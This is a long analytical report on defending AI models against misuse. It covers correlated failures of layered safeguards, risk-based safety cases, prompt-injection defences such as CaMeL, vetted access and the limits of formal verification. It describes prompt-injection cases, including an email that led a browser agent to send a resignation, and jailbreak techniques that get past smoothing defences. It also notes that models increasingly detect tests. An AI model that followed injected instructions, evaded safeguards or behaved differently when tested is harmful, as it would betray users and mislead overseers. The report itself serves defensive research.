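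As a final safeguard, Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks and find attacks that no single exchange would reveal. The rule also covers customers who reach the model through other companies' services, according to CMOtech UK, and Anthropic says it won't use the data to train new Claude models. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that the rule overrides earlier contracts under which Anthropic kept nothing. That could be a reason for a hospital or law firm not to use the model. But without the records, Anthropic can't do much of the detection and repair that the case for layered safeguards depends on.

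### When layers fail together

The case for stacking safeguards usually relies on multiplying their miss rates. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. If the layers all fail on the same inputs, the second and third add nothing, and 10% of attacks still get through.

Most real systems fall somewhere between. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that receive the same input. If the layers miss fractions *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, the share that gets past both is

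*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is 1% when their misses are uncorrelated (*ρ* = 0), 5.5% when *ρ* is 0.5, and 10% when *ρ* is 1.

Critics of defence in depth say that *ρ* is likely to be high because the layers are all trained networks. Anthropic protects Claude models with classifiers that it fine-tuned from other Claude models. An input unlike anything in one network's training data may well be unlike anything in the others'. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares this with Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs. It also cites a study of code from twelve AI models, in which a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the reliability gain it would have given if the programs had failed independently.

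Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two checks on AI agents' actions both fail to block the same action. The test set contained 560 actions that should be blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of these actions, and both missed 5.2%. Adding the second judge therefore cut the misses only by about half, whereas it would have cut them to 1.1% if the judges' misses were independent. But when Yang paired a judge with a fixed list of 174 text-matching rules, both missed only 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent.

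The best reply to the critics is that a developer can choose layers that fail for different reasons, and this result supports it. Cunningham and colleagues report something similar for jailbreaks. The scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. Bans, identity checks and human review differ even more from classifiers, because a phrasing that fools a classifier doesn't help a user pass an identity check. If the layers' failures are partly correlated, an extra layer helps less, but it still helps as long as it catches something the others miss.

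Neither study shows whether layered safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Yang's test actions came from fixed collections, and nobody rewrote them to get past the checks. Someone who knows the rules can write a dangerous action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in a collection they were not written for. Cunningham and colleagues measured the correlation on attacks their red-teamers had already produced, so it doesn't show what would happen if attackers tried to beat the probe and the classifier at once.

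Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked whole stacks of safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model that is several years old. Their automated attack got harmful answers for 57% of the requests with six layers, compared with 65% for the best single layer alone. The estimate from testing each layer separately was 47%, which exaggerated the stack's advantage over the best single layer by more than a factor of two. Separate testing also underestimated how often the safeguards would block harmless prompts. A seven-layer stack failed to answer 83% of them, while adding up the refusals of the separate layers had given 60%. The seventh layer, a classifier, provided nearly all of the protection. Used alone, it cut successful attacks from 74% to 3%, though it let through 19% of attacks of a different style. These numbers don't transfer to a modern commercial system, but they are a good reason to distrust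 any estimate built up from separate layers.

In the same experiments, layers often failed on the same requests because some requests were easy to get past the model with or without a safeguard. Allowing for this removed 71% of the correlation between the layers other than the classifier. So a high correlation doesn't prove the critics' explanation that two detectors share a blind spot.

Settling the question would take tests on deployed systems. Skilled attackers who know about every layer would attack the full stack with several unrelated methods, while testers recorded how each layer handled every input and how the model responded without safeguards. The key measure is the share of one layer's misses that the next layer stops. If that share stays high after attackers have had months to adapt, the shared-blind-spot objection fails for that system. If attacks that get past the classifiers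 also tend to leave nothing suspicious in the logs, the objection is right. Developers could also disclose how many successful jailbreaks their own monitoring found before an outsider reported them. Each layer's own success rate is much less informative. For example, Yang found that an extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20% but stopped nothing that three AI judges together would have let through.

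### Turning attacker effort into an estimate of risk

Even a good measurement of the whole stack doesn't show how much protection is enough. Developers can try to answer that with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For misuse, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes between an inability case, which is an argument that the model can't do anything dangerous enough to matter, and a case that the safeguards keep the risk low. Developers can't make an inability case about cyberattack for a model built on the same base as Mythos 5, so they need the second kind.

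Clymer and colleagues work through an example of this second kind:

1. Experts pick a route to large-scale harm and write a representative set of the requests that someone following it would make.
2. A red team tries to get answers to those requests from the protected model. The result is a curve showing how many requests each member gets answered for a given amount of time spent evading safeguards.
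3. A separate team estimates how long it takes to get back in after a ban, and the developer adds that time to the curve.
4. Experts estimate how many people attempt this harm each year, how long they persist, how much damage a success does, and how the chance of success grows with time, both without AI and with an unprotected model.
5. The developer uses the red team's curve to work out how much the safeguards slow an attacker down, and recalculates the chance of success.
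6. If the added risk is below a threshold set in advance, the developer releases the model. Testing continues afterwards, and if the estimate starts to approach the threshold, the developer has a month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

In symbols, let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the damage from a success, *f*(*t*) the distribution of time that attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*. The yearly risk is

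*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

and the model's contribution is *R* with the protected model minus *R* with no model.

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Ten people a year make an attempt, each gives up after 200 days, and a success kills 10,000 people. With an unprotected model, an attacker's chance of success is 0.15% after 50 days, 0.3% after 100 and 2% after 200. If evading the safeguards takes 100 of the attacker's 200 days, only 100 days of useful work remain, and the chance of success falls from 2% to 0.3%.

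| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected deaths a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 100 | 0 |
| Unprotected model | 2% | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Safeguards use up 100 days | 0.3% | 300 | 200 |
| Safeguards use up 150 days | 0.15% | 150 | 50 |

With a threshold of 100 added deaths, the developer could release the model only with the stronger safeguards. Both versions can be jailbroken, so a rule based only on whether a jailbreak exists would treat them alike. The method also avoids most of the multiplication problem, because the red team attacks the layers together.

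Its weakest inputs are the experts' estimates in step 4. The result is proportional to both *a* and *D*, so if attempts are ten times as common as the experts think, the 50 added deaths in the bottom row become 500. Nobody has good data on how many people would attempt a mass-casualty attack or how long they would keep trying. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They recommend cautious choices, but warn that too much caution would produce false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

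Their case also covers only novices, whom they define as individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A skilled red team is a reasonable stand-in for novices, but the argument doesn't show that the safeguards would stop a well-funded group. Novices also don't have to find their own jailbreaks. Once somebody publishes a universal one, anybody can evade the safeguards in almost no time, so testing has to continue after release.

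The claim that the model behaves the same in tests as in use has become harder to defend. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues supported it partly by arguing that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Models now detect tests more often, so a developer would need new evidence for the claim.

The one-month deadline is the part of the argument that fits Fable 5 worst. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, which would leave enough time to respond. They assume that attackers need at least two weeks, and usually much longer, to do serious harm. That is plausible for someone learning to grow a pathogen, but a criminal who already has access to a company's network may need only one working exploit and could use it the same day. Clymer and colleagues say that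 their argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests, and they leave fast-moving harms as an open question.

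## The case for limiting users and permissions instead of trusting the model

A developer who plans to repair safeguards after noticing a jailbreak may be too late if a criminal needs only one working exploit. Some security engineers therefore assume that somebody will fool the model, and try to limit what fooling it can achieve. They would restrict who can use the most dangerous abilities and what a model can read, change and send while it works. For example, hidden text that tricks an agent into trying to email a stranger does no harm if the agent cannot send email.

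Banks let a clerk pay out small sums alone but require a colleague's approval for large ones, so they don't have to establish that every clerk is honest. Frontier models can be limited in a similar way without a proof about their weights. The model must not be able to override the limits with anything it writes, which usually means putting them in ordinary software that engineers can inspect.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

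Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model often can't distinguish misuse from ordinary use, because the difference depends on facts it never receives. Their main example is a phishing email, which might tell someone that a project deadline is close and ask them to open a link. Only the web page behind the link is malicious, and the attacker has no reason to show it to the model. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would also have to refuse to write legitimate emails, including honest marketing.

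They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be placed outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also favour reviewing accounts afterwards, partly because an investigator may by then have evidence of a real attack.

The strength of the argument depends on how much users lose when a model refuses. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They also accept that developers may reasonably refuse all requests for nude images, because a model can't verify that the person shown has consented and users lose fairly little from a blanket refusal. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to ruling out either approach in general, since some measures make sense inside the model and others around it.

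Refusing everyone does much more harm when the request is for help with the dual-use security work that Fable 5's classifiers block. The alternative is to find out who is asking.

### Why a model mixes instructions with data

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to prompt injection, where the user is the victim. The case for outside limits is at least as good there, but it depends instead on how language models process text.

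When a user asks an agent to summarize a web page, the model reads the request and the page as one sequence of tokens, and any label that marks the page as data is just more tokens. The page has to influence the output, because a summary that didn't depend on it would be useless. But the same computation produces the summary and the agent's next action, and the developer wants the page to affect only the summary.

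David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with few privileges tricks into using its greater privileges on their behalf. Engineers can usually fix such a program, so he adds "inherently" to set language models apart. He is wary of filters that look for known attack phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Willison (2025) similarly argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that an AI detector that catches 99% of known attacks is not good enough for security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

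OpenAI reached much the same conclusion about Atlas, its web browser with an agent that can view pages, click and type as the user would. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in the agent. The attacker placed a malicious email in a test inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks like this, but wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

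David C recommends that while a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who sends you an email can't read your other messages or spend your money, so an agent reading that email shouldn't be able to either. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after such measures, he says, it may be a poor use for a language model.

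### CaMeL, step by step

The rule is awkward to apply because many useful tasks involve reading a stranger's text and then doing something the stranger couldn't do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) addresses this with CaMeL, a design that divides the work among three components. One model, the planner, sees the user's request but never sees untrusted text. A second model, the reader, sees untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan and enforces rules about where data may go.

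Willison gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Suppose an attacker has hidden instructions in that email.

1. The planner reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. The program fetches the latest email, has the reader find Bob's address in it, and sends a fixed reminder to that address.
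2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags it with its source and with who may read it.
3. The reader receives the email and has to return an email address. If the hidden text says to forward the whole inbox, nothing happens, because the reader can't forward anything and the planner never sees the instruction. The hidden text can still get the reader to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's.
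4. The interpreter marks the returned address as untrusted, because it came from an untrusted email.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks its rule for outgoing email, which requires a trusted recipient. If the address isn't one the user already trusts, the interpreter asks for approval.

The attack therefore ends with a question on the user's screen about an unfamiliar address. If the user carelessly approves the address, the attacker receives one line about a meeting. Unlike a detector, CaMeL produces this outcome regardless of how persuasive the hidden text was or whether anyone had seen the phrasing before.

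The tags are the main addition to Willison (2023), *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, which proposed a planner and a reader but didn't track data between them. Debenedetti and colleagues showed why that was insufficient. If a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in a file of meeting notes, anyone who can tamper with the notes can redirect the document without changing any step of the plan. With tags, the interpreter can check whether the recipient is allowed to read the document.

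The same rules give some protection against the model's own mistakes. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaMeLoT* that the rules can block some unsafe actions even when the plan itself is corrupt. But CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it. If a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network, a plan with no approval step would run through all the earlier work before failing. *CaMeLoT* adds software that checks every path through the plan before anything runs and returns the faulty path to the planner for repair.

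### What CaMeL leaves uncovered

CaMeL protects an agent's sequence of actions much better than it protects the accuracy of the data those actions use. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) considers an agent that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. If the plan has fixed the recipient, hidden text in the calendar can't change who gets the email, but it can change what the email says. The boss might then miss a meeting. An altered summary of a contract or a patient's notes could do much more harm.

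The design also treats whatever the user types as trusted, including an attacker's text that the user has pasted in by accident. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this among the design's gaps, together with manipulated outputs and side channels, which leak information indirectly, such as through how long an operation takes. The tags can also miss information. If a program changes a value only when an account balance is high, an unchanged value also reveals something about the balance. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL doesn't tag the value in that case, and notes that nobody has proved CaMeL's tracking sound. The paper presents an alternative with machine-checked proofs about how data flows, though attacks still succeeded in two of 1,296 test runs.

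Defining what such a proof should establish is hard. It can't require that outsiders learn nothing, because an assistant that answers meeting requests is supposed to reveal its user's calendar. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it leaks only what the imaginary one could also leak. It can therefore pass this test even if an injection makes it send out the calendar, which the attacker could have got by asking for a meeting, but it fails if the injection also makes it send out a password-reset code.

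Dongol used proof-checking software to show that an agent meets this standard if, by the time it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool an injection could use. Removing the tools one step later can be too late. The proof covers a wide range of possible model behaviour and doesn't require anyone to read the weights, so it partly satisfies people who demand proof. But it assumes that each injection triggers a single action, and it covers only leaks, not other harms such as an agent being tricked into deleting files. It also doesn't apply to agents whose model chooses every action as it goes.

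### What tight permissions cost

An agent that loses its email tool after reading a message can't reply to it. Dongol notes that a monitor that blocks every action is trivially secure, so anyone assessing a design like this has to measure how much work the agent can still do.

Researchers often measure this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as email and banking. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL completed half as many banking tasks with its data rules on as with them off. Their own agent, whose rules are always on, completed about as many as CaMeL did with its rules off, so rules of this kind don't always reduce task completion so much.

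CaMeL takes some extra preparation to use. Its planner writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs a description of the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed these descriptions to get reasonable results, but calls writing them a modest, one-time job.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to restrict. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which a planner writes the agent's complete instructions before seeing the screen, with alternatives for whatever might appear. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models working normally. It also ran without CaMeL's data rules, because those require actions with a fixed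 meaning, whereas the same click can log a user in or delete a file. An attacker who controls part of the screen can therefore still mislead the agent into choosing the wrong prepared alternative.

Restricting a model's access may reduce its usefulness less when the work is structured. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system that stores sensitive data where the model can't reach it and gives the model short summaries and reference numbers. When the model proposes an action, a separate program carries it out only if it exactly matches the request that the rules approved. The program rejects the action if, for instance, the recipient has changed since approval. With OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini model, SecureClaw completed 60.8% of the ordinary AgentDojo tasks and let through four of the 629 attacks. An unprotected agent built on the same model completed 70.1% of the tasks, but 31.5%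 of the attacks on it succeeded. These are the designers' own results, and they acknowledge that a rule that is too loose can allow the wrong action.

Asking the user to approve risky steps recovers some of the lost usefulness, but an attacker can exploit an approval that is too broad. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply and the system treats that as permission to send any one email, which an injection can use to send private data. If the approval covers only the exact text, the injection can't send anything else. People also tire of approving things. Debenedetti and colleagues list this among CaMeL's limitations, and Willison worries that users who see too many approval requests will say yes to everything.

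The objection that permissions remove much of an agent's value is therefore right about open-ended delegation. OpenAI advises Atlas users to stay logged out of websites where possible and to avoid instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Plenty of people would give a human assistant that instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say their designs "explicitly prevent" agents from solving arbitrary tasks, as quoted in Willison's 2025 post on their paper, and they consider the trade worthwhile. It probably is for processing invoices, where someone can list the steps in advance. But when the user wants the agent to do whatever an email asks, the steps come from the untrusted text, so no one can fix them in advance.

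### Vetted access in 2026

CaMeL does not protect against a user who wants to cause harm, because it treats the user's request as trusted. Developers have approached that problem through vetted access, releasing a model or a capability only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. The developer then knows whether a request for an exploit comes from a security company, which is some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor say a model lacks.

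In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, and in June it split access between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios reported in September that OpenAI would limit the full cyber abilities of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, to a small group of testers.

| Model | Who could use the strongest cyber abilities | What kept them from everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | About 50 organisations | Having no access to the model |
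| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June) | Organisations selected for Mythos 5 | Classifiers on Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | A small group of testers | Restrictions on the model's cyber functions |

These arrangements differ in how much they rely on the model's safeguards. An outsider who wanted to misuse Mythos Preview had to steal an account or the weights, or find an insider to help. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so a good enough jailbreak of Fable 5 would get an attacker much of what the vetting was meant to withhold. The same problem arises whenever a developer sells a model to the public and reserves some of its functions. Vetted access then lets the developer set strict classifiers for the public without depriving professionals of those functions, but the classifiers still have to work.

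If vetting is the only safeguard, some accounts will still fall into the wrong hands. If 50 organisations each give 20 people access, and each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the developer should expect ten thefts a year. The chance of a year with none is about one in 23,000 (0.99^1000). An employee with a genuine account could also misuse it, and no identity check will reveal that beforehand.

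Defenders of vetted access can accept these figures because a thousand known accounts are much easier to watch than millions of anonymous ones, and anyone who steals one has to work quickly before the owner or the developer notices. The developer can require a physical security key to log in, or allow attacks only on systems the customer has shown it owns. These measures make vetted access a strong barrier to casual criminals. They would do less against an intelligence service, which has the resources to steal accounts repeatedly and might need only an hour with each.

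Vetted security teams are also unusually exposed to prompt injection, because their agents read malware and suspicious emails written by attackers. An attacker who hides instructions in malware might be able to redirect an authorised agent without stealing an account, and that agent would be running on a model with fewer refusals than the public version. Organisations with vetted access therefore need tight permissions more than most users do. Logs also help, and David C recommends watching for failed attempts to use tools, since attackers usually have to refine an injection before it works.

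The other serious objection is that small defenders are left out. A list of 50 organisations is unlikely to include a rural hospital or the volunteers who maintain free software that thousands of companies use. Narayanan and Kapoor report that people in cybersecurity have generally concluded it is better for everyone to have offensive tools than for only attackers to have them. People who favour limits on models can therefore disagree sharply about limits on users.

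Part of the difficulty is the time vetting takes. If each organisation takes ten hours of staff time, 50 organisations take 500 hours, and 50,000 take 500,000 hours, or about 280 working years. Quicker checks would admit more impostors. A developer could instead give access to security companies that serve small customers, or let anyone test a system after proving that they control it. Small organisations that install updates would also benefit when a large software company uses its access to find and fix flaws in a widely used product. That doesn't help the hospital if it depends on old or custom-built software that no vetted organisation is responsible for.

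## Whether a trained model's security can be proved

Engineers can prove that an agent without an email tool won't send email, because that proof concerns the ordinary software around the model. But a rule against releasing a model without proof usually requires a proof about what the trained model itself will write or do. Such a proof needs a formal statement of the property to be proved, a defined set of inputs, and a method that covers every input in the set.

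Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the problem as

∀*x* ∈ *X*, *ψ*(*f*(*x*)),

where *f* is the network, *X* is the set of inputs, and *ψ* is the property that every output must have. For a network that reads handwritten digits, *X* might contain every image that differs from one picture of a 7 by at most 2% in each pixel, and *ψ* might be "the answer is 7". Testing can't settle this. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey has about 10^816 such variants.

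### How a verifier covers every input

Verifiers calculate with ranges instead of trying inputs one at a time. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and one layer of a network computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, simple range arithmetic gives −4 to 4. That range is correct but wider than necessary, because *x*₂ cancels and the sum is 2*x*₁, which stays between −2 and 2. A verifier using the wider range can't prove that the sum stays below 3, even though it does. Better methods track how each value depends on the original inputs, which gives the exact range here.

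The bounds become looser in deeper networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin compared a method that tracks these dependencies with a version that uses simple ranges in some places instead. The two gave almost identical results on a two-layer network, but their final bounds differed by 750 or more on a six-layer network.

When the bounds are too loose to decide, a complete verifier splits the problem into cases. Many networks are built from units that output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. The verifier picks a unit whose input could be negative or positive, handles the two cases separately, and repeats. Fifty such units can produce 2^50 cases, about a quadrillion. Good tools discard most of them early, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

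Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. Thirteen tools ran on single rented cloud machines, with at most six hours for each set of problems. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The organisers generally don't know the right answers beforehand, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it. This check is imperfect because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can change the result in borderline cases.

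The networks are small by frontier standards. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Vorobyov and Ilyushin have since obtained a complete proof for a larger network that sorts images into 100 categories. The 2026 competition included problems about VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million weights. A model with a trillion weights would be about 7,000 times larger.

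The number of weights alone can be a misleading measure of how large a problem these proofs can handle, because depth and the size of the input set matter at least as much. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also computed bounds for a network with more than a billion weights, but it had only one hidden layer, and they were measuring memory use. Most of these proofs concern tiny changes to a single picture.

### Why "never helps build a weapon" resists a formal statement

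Even with unlimited computing power, nobody could prove that a chatbot never helps anyone build a weapon, because nobody can write down *ψ*, the property to be proved. Dalrymple and colleagues noted that whether advice is harmful depends on who reads it. A page on handling a corrosive chemical might be useless to a professional chemist, save a student from injury, and give a poisoner the step they were missing.

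A developer could replace the property with one a computer can check. A list of banned phrases is formal, but an answer can avoid them all and still be harmful. A trained classifier is also formal, in the sense that it gives every text a definite label. The proof would then show that the model never writes anything the classifier flags, which is only as reassuring as the classifier is accurate.

In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) fix one prompt and try to calculate the total probability of every harmful answer the model might give to it. The exact calculation is intractable because the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, which makes the number of possible answers astronomical. They therefore follow only the most likely tokens and use another model to judge which of the resulting answers are harmful. If they keep 99% of the probability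 at each of 100 steps, they are guaranteed to have examined only about 37% of the total probability (0.99^100).

The method is still useful for finding weak refusals. Four small open models refused every harmful request when they gave their single most likely answer. But the explored answers that the judge called harmful had a total probability of 0.004 for one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.211 for another, Mistral-7B. Proving a model secure would require exploring its answers this way for every prompt, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 prompts of exactly 100 tokens.

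### Randomised smoothing

Image classification avoids much of the specification problem, since "the answer doesn't change" is easy to state. Randomised smoothing, which Lecuyer and colleagues first proposed as a provable defence, also avoids the limit on size, because it only queries the classifier and doesn't analyse its weights. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the classifier on each, and returns the most common answer.

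The certificate covers this combined procedure, known as the smoothed classifier. Earlier proofs had understated how much protection it gives, and Cohen and colleagues proved the strongest guarantee possible. If someone changes the picture by less than a distance *R*, the most common answer provably stays the same, where

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)).

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. On a noisy copy, the original classifier gives its most common answer with probability at least *p*_A and each other answer with probability at most *p*_B. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution's cumulative function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 because 99% of the area under a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared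 changes to the pixel values.

With *σ* = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.99 and *p*_B = 0.01,

*R* = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

An attacker could use up that distance by changing 100 pixel values by about 30 levels each, out of 255.

The proof assumes the worst classifier consistent with what is known. Moving the picture also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues show that, when there are two possible answers, the worst classifier divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. In the example, a change of 0.5 could lower the leading answer's share from 99% to 91% at worst, and a change of 1.0 could lower it to 63%. A change of 1.16 could lower it to 50%, so the guarantee ends there. No larger radius can be proved from the two probabilities alone.

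A tester has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty. To claim *p*_A ≥ 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, the tester needs 688 noisy copies that all get the same answer from the classifier. The noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of picture, Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of pictures, and within a radius of 3 for only 12%. The noisier classifier needed for the larger radius was right on 44% of unaltered pictures.

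### From pixels to words

Smoothing can use other kinds of noise, but somebody has to choose a distance. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) includes a distance between noise distributions in its general definition of such a guarantee. A person usually sees the same thing in two pictures whose pixel values differ only slightly, but text has no equally good measure. "How do I disarm this bomb?" and "How do I arm this bomb?" differ by three letters, while a French translation of the second changes nearly every letter and keeps the meaning. A developer could measure distance inside another neural network that represents meaning, but the certificate would then depend on that network representing meaning correctly.

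Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) applied smoothing to jailbreaks in *SmoothLLM*. They noticed that jailbreaks generated by automated search often stop working after a few random typos. Their defence makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, runs the model on all of them, and takes the majority result. Its certificate assumes that the attacker has added a suffix to a harmful request, and that changing at least *k* characters of the suffix always defeats the attack.

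Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) argue in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that this assumption rarely holds. On two models with 7 billion weights, they found that the attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but didn't reach zero. They instead assume that once at least *k* characters of the suffix have changed, the attack works with probability at most *ε*, rather than never.

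In the paper's worked example, a company wants to stop 95% of one kind of attack on Llama 2 and sets *ε* at 0.05. The fitted curve for that attack is 0.292*e*^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013, which first falls below 0.05 at *k* = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24 at random. At least six of those changes will land in the suffix about 98% of the time, so each copy defeats the attack with a probability of at least about 0.93. A majority vote among ten copies would easily exceed the 95% target.

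The certificate's calculation is sound, but it needs the 5% limit to hold for the particular suffix an attacker uses, and the curve measures only an average over many suffixes. The average would look the same if 95% of suffixes always failed after six changes and 5% always survived. Voting would not stop the suffixes that survive, and an attacker would look for one of them.

Changing characters also does little to stop a jailbreak that works through its meaning, such as a fictional scenario. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) proposes paraphrasing and summarizing the prompt instead, then voting on the results. The evidence for this defence is experimental. Paraphrasing that preserves the meaning of innocent requests may well preserve the meaning of harmful ones too.

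In August 2026, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested these ideas in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They ran 100 fluent, meaning-based jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, against six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion weights. For each defence, they predicted the results they would see if its assumption failed.

| Defence | What it assumes about the attack | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
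| None | – | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | It breaks after a few character changes | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | It is a short suffix that can be deleted | 13.2% |
| Semantic smoothing | Rewording breaks it | 16.0% |

Erase-and-Check is the clearest example of a defence whose proof is correct but doesn't cover some attacks. It deletes tokens one at a time from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If an attacker has added a suffix no longer than the deletion limit, one of those versions must be the original harmful request, so the defence catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches that request alone. This doesn't help when the harmful meaning is spread through the whole prompt, because no shortened version isolates it. In the audit, the success rate was the same with deletion limits of 10%, 30% and 50% of the prompt.

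The audit is better evidence that these defences fail to help than that they do harm. Four models refused all 100 attacks without any defence, so the averages mostly reflect the other two. SmoothLLM appeared to raise the success rate on one of those, Phi-4, from 24% to 38%, but with 30 combinations of model and defence, a few large changes could occur by chance. The attackers didn't know which defence they faced, so the results probably understate what a determined attacker could do. The theoretical results in Maloyan's thesis are similarly limited, with a proved bound on vulnerability to localised attacks but only an empirical model for the rest.

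### Proofs that use an understanding of the model

Another approach is to work out how a network does its job and use the explanation to shorten the proof. Gross and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each had one layer and had learned to pick the largest of a few numbers.

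Brute force, or running such a model on every possible input, can prove how accurate it is. If the model takes four numbers from 0 to 63, it has about 17 million possible inputs. A researcher who knows how the model compares numbers can cover many of them at once by checking that mechanism. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the model's weights and an explanation of how it works, and returns a guaranteed lower limit on its accuracy. Better explanations give shorter proofs and tighter limits, so the method also tests whether an explanation is right.

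The main obstacle to proving things about larger models is that a real network never exactly matches a simple explanation of how it works. The proof has to assume the worst case for every error the explanation leaves out, and these errors compound from one step to the next until the guarantee is almost meaningless. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for heuristic guarantees about typical cases, but security depends on unusual ones. Even a strict guarantee of 99.9% accuracy would leave an attacker free to search for failures in the other 0.1%.

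As recently as October 2026, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* described language model verification as relying mainly on probing and testing. The paper links transformers mathematically to an older, better-understood class of machines. This may give verifiers new tools, but it is still far from a certificate for a frontier model.

### What the impossibility theorems establish

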